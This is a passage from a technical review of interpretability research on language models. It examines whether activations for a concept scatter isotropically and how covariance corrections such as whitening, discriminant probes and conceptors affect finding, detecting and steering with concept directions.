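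If the regions were round, ten directions would account for about 0.4% of the scatter in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 0.2% in Llama's 4,096. The actual reductions are 25–32%. K-means centres are chosen to minimise the error, so the ten directions probably account for at least this much of the scatter around the mixture's own centres. A region with a quarter of its variance along ten directions has a participation ratio of at most 160, however evenly the rest is spread.

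This is strong evidence against isotropy within regions. The reductions are about as large with 32,000 regions as with 1,000, so dividing the space more finely doesn't remove the unevenness. But the comparison doesn't show whether the regions share a shape, because each has its own ten directions. Testing that would require a mixture with many centres that share one set of directions.

### Regions and concepts

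Regions are not the same as labelled concepts. Some are narrow, such as one for the word "in" in different contexts, and others cover broad subjects such as films. As the number of regions increased, most of Gemma's became narrow, but most of Llama's remained broad even at 32,000. A concept can also span several regions. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with any of its three nearest neighbours, and 61% did. For example, several regions for particular emotions together form a larger area for emotions in general.

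The directions within a region often correspond to narrower concepts. Moving an activation towards the centre of one region makes Llama more likely to produce words for genres, such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Within that region, one direction makes "fantasy" and "adventure" more likely, another "television" and "series", and a third "detective" and "espionage". In a region for the word "National", separate directions correspond to historic registers, sports leagues and government bodies. These narrower concepts stretch the broader concept's cloud in the same way that breeds stretch the cloud for dogs.

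Some of these directions also affect the model's answers. Shafran and colleagues tested this on a benchmark for methods that locate the part of an activation carrying a particular piece of information. The experimenter replaces that part with its counterpart from another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. One task concerns the pointer that a model uses to track the right option in a multiple-choice question. The others concern attributes of entities, such as a city's continent, country or language.

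For these tests, they trained separate mixtures on the benchmark's data, with 25 to 250 regions and 10 to 50 directions per region. A supervised procedure then selected the useful components. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows results for distributed alignment search, the leading supervised method, which learns the relevant directions from the task.

| Model and task | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Alignment search |
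|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

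The mixture did better than the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks and better than principal components on seven. To find out where the information was, Shafran and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma using only the regions' centres. Accuracy hardly changed on the entity tasks (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country) but fell from 80% to 39% on the multiple-choice task.

The pointer therefore depends on variation within regions, at least when there are so few regions. If the regions were round, the fitted directions would be arbitrary, and selecting a few of them would be unlikely to isolate the pointer. But the result doesn't rule out smaller round clusters, because a mixture with thousands of centres might have separated the pointer's values without directions. A single factor-analysis model, with one centre and one set of directions, did as well as the mixture on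 the entity tasks but reached only 35% on multiple choice in both language models.

The steering results are weaker evidence about shape because they use only the regions' centres. Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way towards a region's centre and let the model complete the phrase "I think that". Another language model scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's theme. Steering with the mixtures' centres roughly doubled the median score on Gemma compared with sparse autoencoders and differences of means. On Llama, it raised the score by about a third on average, with weaker results at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better still. Moving towards a centre also removes part of the original activation, whereas the sparse autoencoder and difference-of-means methods added a vector to it, so the advantage over them might come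 from the type of intervention.

### The scatter of a single word

Sentences that contain the same word give a more direct view of one concept. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words, including "hope", "road" and "carpet". They recorded the word's activation in each passage in 23 language models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters.

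They then tested whether different models arrange the same passages in the same way. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 if two clouds are identical apart from rotation and overall size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For most pairs of models it was above 0.7 at corresponding depths, though it fell modestly near the final layers. The scatter within a word's cloud is therefore largely systematic, and models trained separately by different companies share much of it. This partly meets Yao and colleagues' requirement that a geometric property be stable across training runs before anyone attributes it to language models in general.

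Agreement between models doesn't show whether the clouds are round or elongated, because two identical clouds of either shape would score 1. But one term in the calculation estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the word's covariance, without small-sample bias, and the participation ratio can be computed from that sum and the total variance. Hu and colleagues use the term only to compare models, but their data could settle the question of shape for 40 concepts with little extra work.

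In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues measured how context changes a word's activation. They placed each of about 1,000 words after a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and after five prompts that each drew attention to something specific, such as the feelings the word evokes. They then subtracted the word's neutral-prompt activation from each of the other five, which gave five shifts per word. In four models, the direction in which the shifts varied most accounted for 7–15% of their variance.

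Hu and colleagues emphasise that no single direction dominates, which matters for methods that steer with a single vector. But the shifts are far from isotropic. In a sample of 1,000 from an isotropic distribution in about 4,000 dimensions, the leading direction would account for only about 0.2% of the variance. A leading share of 7% means that the participation ratio is below 190. This is the spread of one kind of shift across many words, so it doesn't give the covariance of any one word.

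The experiment also provides evidence about the common-shape hypothesis. When the context changed, a word's shift was typically 38–50 degrees away from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. The response to context is therefore partly shared and partly specific to each word. Abstract words departed more from the average direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less than others. If every word moved by the same vector, all the words' clouds would have the same shape and size. Given these differences, it would be surprising if the clouds all had exactly the same shape.

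### The scatter of a single trait

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) is a study of steering, but it contains enough information to test isotropy within concepts. It covers seven traits, such as sycophancy and optimism, in three language models. For each trait, Razdan and Balamurugan paired each of five instructions to display the trait with each of 20 questions, then averaged the model's activations within each of the 100 responses.

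They then fitted a conceptor to each trait. This is a matrix that keeps most of an activation's deviation from the mean along directions where the trait's examples vary a lot, and little of it elsewhere. Along an axis with variance λ, it multiplies the deviation by

λ / (λ + 1/α²),

where the setting α, called the aperture, controls how much it keeps. Directions in which the examples don't vary at all disappear.

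For four of the traits, Razdan and Balamurugan fitted the conceptor to 80 responses and applied it to the 20 responses to other questions. At their largest aperture, the conceptor's doubled output was typically between 53% and 130% as long as the original deviations, so the conceptor itself kept between 26% and 65% of their length, or between 7% and 42% of their squared length.

The activations from eighty responses can vary around their mean in at most 79 directions. If the activations for a trait were isotropic, those directions would contain only 1.9% of the variance of new examples in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.1% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A conceptor can only shrink deviations, so the true share in those directions was at least 7% in all twelve combinations of trait and model. The activations therefore do not appear to be isotropic in any of the twelve. Because the test used new examples,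 this result is not an artefact of fitting eigenvalues to a small sample.

The five instructions may explain part of the unevenness. They occur in both the fitted and the new responses, and the activations for each instruction probably have their own mean. Responses to a single instruction might therefore be closer to isotropic than the full set of responses that display the trait. But someone looking for a "sycophancy" direction would want it to work across instructions, so the full set is the relevant one.

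Razdan and Balamurugan also compared the effective rank of two conceptors at later layers. They fitted one to responses that displayed the trait, and the other to differences between paired responses to the same question, one with the trait and one without. The effective rank was higher for the differences in all 21 combinations of trait and model. Pairing could raise the effective rank by cancelling variation that comes from the shared question. Cornet and colleagues pair inputs at random, so this cancellation doesn't occur in their differences.

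However, the effective rank of a conceptor depends on a cloud's size as well as its shape. Suppose that 1/α² is 400 and a cloud has variances of 400 and 40 along two axes. The conceptor multiplies deviations along them by 0.50 and 0.09. If both variances were ten times as large, the multipliers would be 0.91 and 0.50, which are proportionally much closer. Enlarging a cloud without changing its shape therefore raises the effective rank, so the paired differences might have had a higher effective rank only because they were more spread out.

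### Uneven signals within a concept

Examples of a concept can also differ in how strongly they express it. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, projected individual token activations onto concept directions in CLIP, the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B and a version of Llama that handles images and text. Tokens from inputs without a concept had roughly normal scores centred on zero. The scores of tokens labelled with the concept had a long upper tail, so a few were very high while many looked no different from those of tokens without it.

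In one collection of images, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored higher than 98% of the other tokens, even at the best layer. But the high scores were reliable. Goldberg and colleagues used only the highest-scoring token in each text to detect concepts. On Llama, this gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.45 for emotions in online comments. The best alternative, which used a summary vector for the whole text, scored 0.35. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded.

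They explain the tail with a simplified model of an attention head that both reads and writes a concept direction. If sᵢ is token i's score, the head changes it to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ,

where λ is the strength of the head and aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. Tokens with high scores pay more attention to other tokens with high scores, so their scores rise by more. Goldberg and colleagues prove that this widens every gap between two scores, and that the gaps at the top grow fastest when the scores, weighted by attention, are skewed upwards. After enough layers, attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences shrink again.

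As with the whole cloud, skewness means that the concept's examples are not spherically symmetric, but their covariance could still be isotropic. The mechanism makes that less likely because it adds variance along only one direction.

This kind of elongation might not interfere with finding that direction. If the cloud is otherwise round and the extra variance lies along the line between the means, the difference of means is still Fisher's direction. But the elongation would be a problem for the common-shape hypothesis, because each concept's cloud would be stretched along its own direction.

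The labels may account for part of the tail. When annotators mark a passage as joyful, every token in it gets the label, including words unrelated to joy, such as "the". A covariance measured from labelled passages would therefore describe a mixture of a few tokens that express the concept and many that don't.

### The spread of concept vectors

Measurements of the concept vectors themselves show that the directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on language models are not isotropic. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix follow a power law, falling in proportion to some power of their rank, and they fall most steeply in the middle layers. If the eigenvalues in 768 dimensions were inversely proportional to their rank, for example, the participation ratio would be about 32.

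The shape of the cloud of dictionary directions does not directly show how examples scatter within a concept. A dictionary might contain hundreds of similar directions for animals and only a few for grammar, which would stretch the cloud even if the examples of every concept were scattered equally in all directions. Dictionary directions also usually have the same length, so a concept that appears in one text in a million counts as much as one that appears in every sentence.

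Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, report that in 17 models, concept vectors computed as differences of means tend to lie along low-variance directions of the output vectors, which a model uses to score possible next tokens. The covariance of the output vectors doesn't describe how the activations of any concept are distributed. Cornet and colleagues' probe losses on text don't show the shape of concepts either.

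## Whether correcting for covariance yields better concepts

If examples scatter as unevenly within concepts as these measurements suggest, methods that allow for the unevenness should find better concept directions. On all 11 datasets used to test CLIP, a classifier with a shared covariance beat one that used only class means, but Cornet and colleagues' quadratic extension brought no improvement. Results for language models are also mixed, partly because researchers correct for different covariances: that within concepts, that of all activations, or that of the output vectors with which a model scores possible next tokens. Only the covariance within concepts bears directly on the isotropy assumption.

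### One direction to detect, another to intervene

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced mass-mean probing to study how language models represent true and false statements. The method starts from the difference of means, δ, between the activations for true statements and those for false ones. To intervene, it adds a multiple of δ to the model's activations. To classify a statement with activation x, it computes

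score(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹x,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each group's own mean. This is the within-concept covariance, so the probe detects along the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ and intervenes along the plain difference.

The two level cigars show why one direction shouldn't be used both to detect a concept and to move activations towards it. Their means differ by (2, 2), and the best detector weights the coordinates by (1, 9). Adding (2, 2) to one mean gives the other. Adding (0.24, 2.20), which lies along the detector's direction, changes the detector's score by the same amount but leaves the horizontal coordinate about 1.8 units short of the other mean. The score would indicate a complete change of concept even though most of the horizontal change was missing.

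*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, unpenalized logistic regression also converges to the discriminant direction as the amount of data grows. Many ordinary probes therefore correct for covariance without estimating a covariance matrix.

Experiments mostly support using the plain difference of means to intervene on a model. Gangloff (2026) describes two in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. In one, the difference of means steered a model better than the best probe's weights did. In the other, Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes had more causal influence on a model's answers than logistic-regression probes of similar accuracy.

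The evidence on detection is less consistent with the theory. According to Gangloff's summary, the best detectors on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering with them, were plain differences of means, which don't correct for covariance. This may be because a correction estimated from limited data can lose more accuracy than it gains.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) moves gradually from a linear probe's weights to the difference of means on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and the results improve steadily. The aim was to specify a concept rather than detect it, so this fits the distinction between filters and patterns and doesn't show that covariance is unimportant for detection.

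Covariance also matters when researchers compare two probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measures how well probes for truthfulness transfer from one kind of data to another. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. Two probes whose scores rise and fall together will classify similarly.

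This formula is consistent with the discriminant direction, even though it multiplies by Σ and the discriminant direction requires Σ⁻¹. Whitening divides a difference of means by the standard deviation in each direction, and it multiplies a probe's weights by that standard deviation to keep the scores the same. For the cigars, both the difference (2, 2) and the weights (1, 9) then point along (1, 3). After whitening with the right covariance, the direction that describes a concept is also the one that detects it.

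### Whitening by the output vectors

Park and colleagues' causal inner product whitens the output vectors instead. If C is their covariance, the causal inner product of two of them is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v.

The matrix C comes from the model's weights, not from activations, and whitening with it can elongate a round concept. Keeping the model's predictions the same requires opposite changes to the output vectors and the activations, so shrinking the output vectors along one axis stretches every concept's cloud of activations along that axis.

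Park and colleagues later applied this inner product to hierarchies of concepts. Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and their experiments on the language model Gemma-2B matched this prediction. Critics then ran the same code on concepts for which the theory makes no such prediction, and found similar right angles for emotions, for made-up categories filled with unrelated words, and even for random, untrained output vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect the vectors for opposite emotions to be roughly opposite.

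Whitening produces such angles almost automatically. If a vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions, and the output vectors are linearly independent, whitening them without subtracting their mean makes them equally long and perpendicular to one another. If any three of these vectors are scaled to length 1 and averaged to form a "parent", the parent's dot product with each of the three is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The parent is therefore exactly perpendicular to the difference between any of the three and the parent, whatever the tokens mean. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so the angles can't all be exactly 90°, but two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

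In this example, as in a hierarchy of word lists, the parent's examples include the child's. Gangloff tested the prediction in two language models on 32 mathematical structures, with a separate collection of texts for each structure. A group is a kind of monoid, for instance, so "monoid" is a parent of "group". The analysis used Park and colleagues' later estimator, but whitened with the covariance of activations over all the texts instead of the covariance of the output vectors.

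According to the theory, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's should be 0. Gangloff found cosines of −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 with an unrelated concept in place of the parent. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71. The whitened vectors for a concept and its parent therefore looked almost as unrelated as those for two random concepts.

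The relationship was much clearer without whitening. Gangloff also computed concept vectors by averaging the activations for each concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. When projected onto the parent's vector, texts about a concept scored on average 72–85% as high as texts about the parent itself. Their scores on unrelated structures were close to zero.

The whitened estimator may have hidden this relationship because it had too little data. It also uses the covariance within each concept's texts, and Gangloff had at most 90 texts per concept in spaces of several thousand dimensions. Estimation errors make related vectors look closer to perpendicular. The result is therefore evidence against this estimator on samples of this size, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a well-estimated within-concept covariance.

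Acharya and colleagues tested the causal inner product by transferring concept vectors between languages. They compared the standard approach, which finds the rotation that best aligns one language's vectors with another's, with a version that first whitens by the covariance of the output vectors. As a control, they whitened with a fake covariance that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, true whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

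The method won only half its comparisons, so the results don't support the conclusion by Acharya and colleagues that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions and not from the particular directions in the true covariance. The test may also have been too weak to detect a benefit, because they added 0.1 to every eigenvalue for stability. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, the average eigenvalue exceeds 0.1 only if the output vectors' average squared length is more than about 205. If it is much smaller, both kinds of whitening leave most directions almost unchanged, so we would expect a tie.

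Acharya and colleagues may also have applied the correction in the wrong direction. They multiply concept vectors by the inverse square root of the output covariance, which is right for output vectors, but activations should be multiplied by the square root itself. If the transferred vectors were differences between activations, as in the study's main experiments, the test did not apply the causal inner product as the theory requires.

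### Concepts in low-variance directions

The same study led Acharya and colleagues to ask which directions concept vectors occupy. They ordered the main axes of the output vectors from highest variance to lowest and counted how many were needed to cover half of a concept vector's squared length. Across the 17 models, these axes held on average 93% of the output vectors' variance, compared with 76% for random directions. They held 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and 77% in Llama-3.2-3B, where concept vectors were no different from random directions on this measure.

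A related score is 0 if a vector's squared length is spread across the axes in proportion to their variance, and negative if more of it lies along low-variance axes. Concept vectors had negative average scores in all 17 models, but random directions also score below zero because they give every axis equal weight. In 13 of the 17 models, concept vectors lay more along low-variance axes than random directions of the same length did. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

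Subtracting one group's mean from another's can cancel high-variance components that both groups share. To check whether this explained the negative scores, Acharya and colleagues also tested linear probes and sparse-autoencoder directions, which scored negative too. But these results add little without a comparison to random directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions, while differences of means scored −0.272. The evidence that concepts avoid high-variance axes therefore comes mainly from differences of means.

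These results suggest that methods that keep only a dataset's leading principal components can lose much of a concept vector. In 14 of the 17 models, the axes holding 90% of the output vectors' variance would cover less than half of the squared length of a typical concept vector. The discarded axes can also contain usable information. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the axes. The top tenth held 26–40% of the variance and the bottom tenth only 1.5–2.6%. Yet classifiers using the top tenth were more accurate by at most about five percentage points, and in both Qwen2.5 models tested, those using the bottom tenth were more accurate.

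The warning is indirect because Acharya and colleagues did not measure the covariance of activations, from which researchers usually compute principal components. The two cigar-shaped clouds show how the same problem could arise with activations. The first principal component of the combined clouds is nearly horizontal, and a detector that uses only this component is 65% accurate, compared with 85% for one that uses the best direction. Principal components preserve the variance of the whole cloud, but detection depends on how far apart the concepts are relative to the scatter within them.

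### Whitening before training a sparse autoencoder

Unsupervised methods have no labels, so they can't compute a within-concept covariance, but they can whiten all the activations together. This might help a sparse autoencoder, since the usual reconstruction error weights each direction by its variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on activations from one middle layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU autoencoders, whose loss penalizes many or large entries, and Top-K autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. The table shows the average scores, and higher is better in every row.

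| Measure | ReLU, standard | ReLU, whitened | Top-K, standard | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Model's prediction quality preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one concept and sparing others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

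The third row is closest to Cornet and colleagues' probe loss because it measures how well a single extracted direction predicts a label. Whitening raised this accuracy by about five percentage points for both kinds of autoencoder across 35 yes-or-no tasks. This is the best evidence that correcting for covariance helps an unsupervised method find recognisable concepts.

The other gains are less impressive than they look. The last score rose by 372% for ReLU autoencoders, but from close to zero. On both removal tasks, whitened ReLU autoencoders still did worse than unwhitened Top-K autoencoders, and whitening made no significant difference to the Top-K scores. Whitening may therefore have compensated for a weakness of the ReLU design that Top-K autoencoders don't have.

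Whitening also made reconstruction slightly worse. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives every direction equal importance, so the autoencoder may spend some of its capacity on noise. This explanation would fit best if training measured errors in the whitened space. However, they describe undoing the whitening before calculating the error, and high-variance directions still count for more in the original space.

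Much of the benefit of whitening can come from correcting a single dominant direction. In some language models, a few tokens have enormous activations in a few coordinates, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared whitening with removing that component before training and adding it back afterwards. They measured the share of the remaining variance that a Top-K autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

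| Model | Standard | Whitened | First component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 19.6% | 20.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.3% |

Whitening helped substantially only in Qwen, where removing one direction worked almost as well. This may be because the whitening procedure added one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue for stability. In Qwen, the variances of all the other directions sum to only about twelve times the added amount, so at most a dozen of those 3,583 directions can have variance greater than that amount. The procedure therefore shrank the dominant direction but left the relative variances of most others almost unchanged, so the result doesn't show what full whitening would do.

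Removing the first component also made the extracted directions more reproducible. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important directions that recurred in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In those models, researchers can avoid a serious problem without equalising the variance of every direction.

### Whitening or subtracting the mean

Some of whitening's apparent benefit may come from its first step, subtracting the mean. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied dead dictionary entries, which never activate. For AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, subtracting the mean cut the share of dead entries at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. A few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, still had dead entries because most of the variance in their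 activations lay along a few directions, and whitening fixed this. For every language model in the study, they could train an autoencoder with no dead entries, so dead entries are unlikely to explain Sarawatula and Klindt's results.

Subtracting the mean may matter more when researchers compare words by cosine similarity. Word embedding association tests measure bias by checking, for example, whether names of musical instruments are closer than names of weapons to pleasant words. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* applied ten such tests to seven models before and after whitening the full set of embeddings. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the effect for instruments and weapons changed from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant than instruments, to 1.05.

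The true amount of bias in a model isn't known, so these changes don't show that whitening made the tests more accurate. Human similarity ratings provide a better check. On one set of word pairs, the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62. But on a sentence-similarity benchmark, whitening lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.58 for BERT and from 0.84 to 0.79 for a version of BERT trained to compare sentences.

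The study has no control that subtracts the mean without equalising the variances, so it is unclear how much of GPT-2's improvement came from correcting the covariance.

Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts made such a comparison, starting with concept vectors computed by subtracting the average activation for general mathematical texts. These vectors ranked a text about the concept above another text 67% of the time in the smaller model and 63% in the larger. Removing the ten leading principal components raised both figures to 74%. Keeping those components but subtracting the average over all the concepts instead raised them to 75% and 74%. Subtracting a better average therefore helped as much as removing the directions of highest variance.

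### The danger of poorly estimated directions

Any direction estimated from a sample contains error. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, represent the resulting variation with a Gaussian concept subspace. For each concept, they used GPT-4o to write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a linear probe on a language model's activations for them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then fitted a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance to the 1,000 weight vectors. Vectors sampled from near its centre made a model's film reviews more joyful while keeping them fluent, and did this better than a single probe or a difference of means.

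This distribution shows how much a probe's weights change from one sample of descriptions to the next, not how the concept's activations are spread. If each probe were trained on four times as many independent descriptions, the distribution should become roughly half as wide, while the cloud of activations would stay the same. The shape of a Gaussian concept subspace, round or elongated, is therefore not evidence for or against the isotropy hypothesis.

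Whitening can make estimation error much worse, because it divides each direction by its estimated standard deviation. If the sample varies less than the concept does along some direction, whitening stretches that direction too much. Suppose an analyst whitens a normally distributed concept in 768 dimensions, using a covariance estimated from 1,300 of its examples. Those examples would then have a variance of 1 in every direction, but new examples of the same concept would have variances ranging from about 0.3 to 18.5. This would happen whatever the concept's true shape, so even a round concept would become strongly elongated.

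Larger samples reduce the problem. Sarawatula and Klindt estimated Gemma's covariance from 32,768 activations in 2,304 dimensions. If the activations were independent and normally distributed, the variances of new activations after whitening would range from about 0.6 to 1.9. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true range was probably wider.

Linear probes trained without a penalty on large weights can have the same problem. In any sample, a direction unrelated to the label will have some small covariance with it by chance, and a least-squares probe divides this covariance by the direction's variance. Low-variance directions can therefore dominate the probe's weights even though each has little effect on the probe's predictions.

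*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports this pattern in least-squares probes. Most of the probes' weight lay along directions whose covariance with the target was no larger than sampling error. The relationship between these directions and the target didn't recur on a separate set of prompts, and swapping activations along them between inputs didn't change the model's output in the expected way.

Adding a constant to every eigenvalue before whitening limits the amplification. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* adds 0.001, for example. The right constant depends on the scale of the activations. If it is too small, the noise remains, and if it is too large, it undoes most of the whitening, as in Qwen. Penalising large weights protects a probe in a similar way. But the argument in *Pretty Linear Liars* does not guarantee that a penalised probe will find the directions the network uses, and does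 not establish whether those directions have high or low variance.
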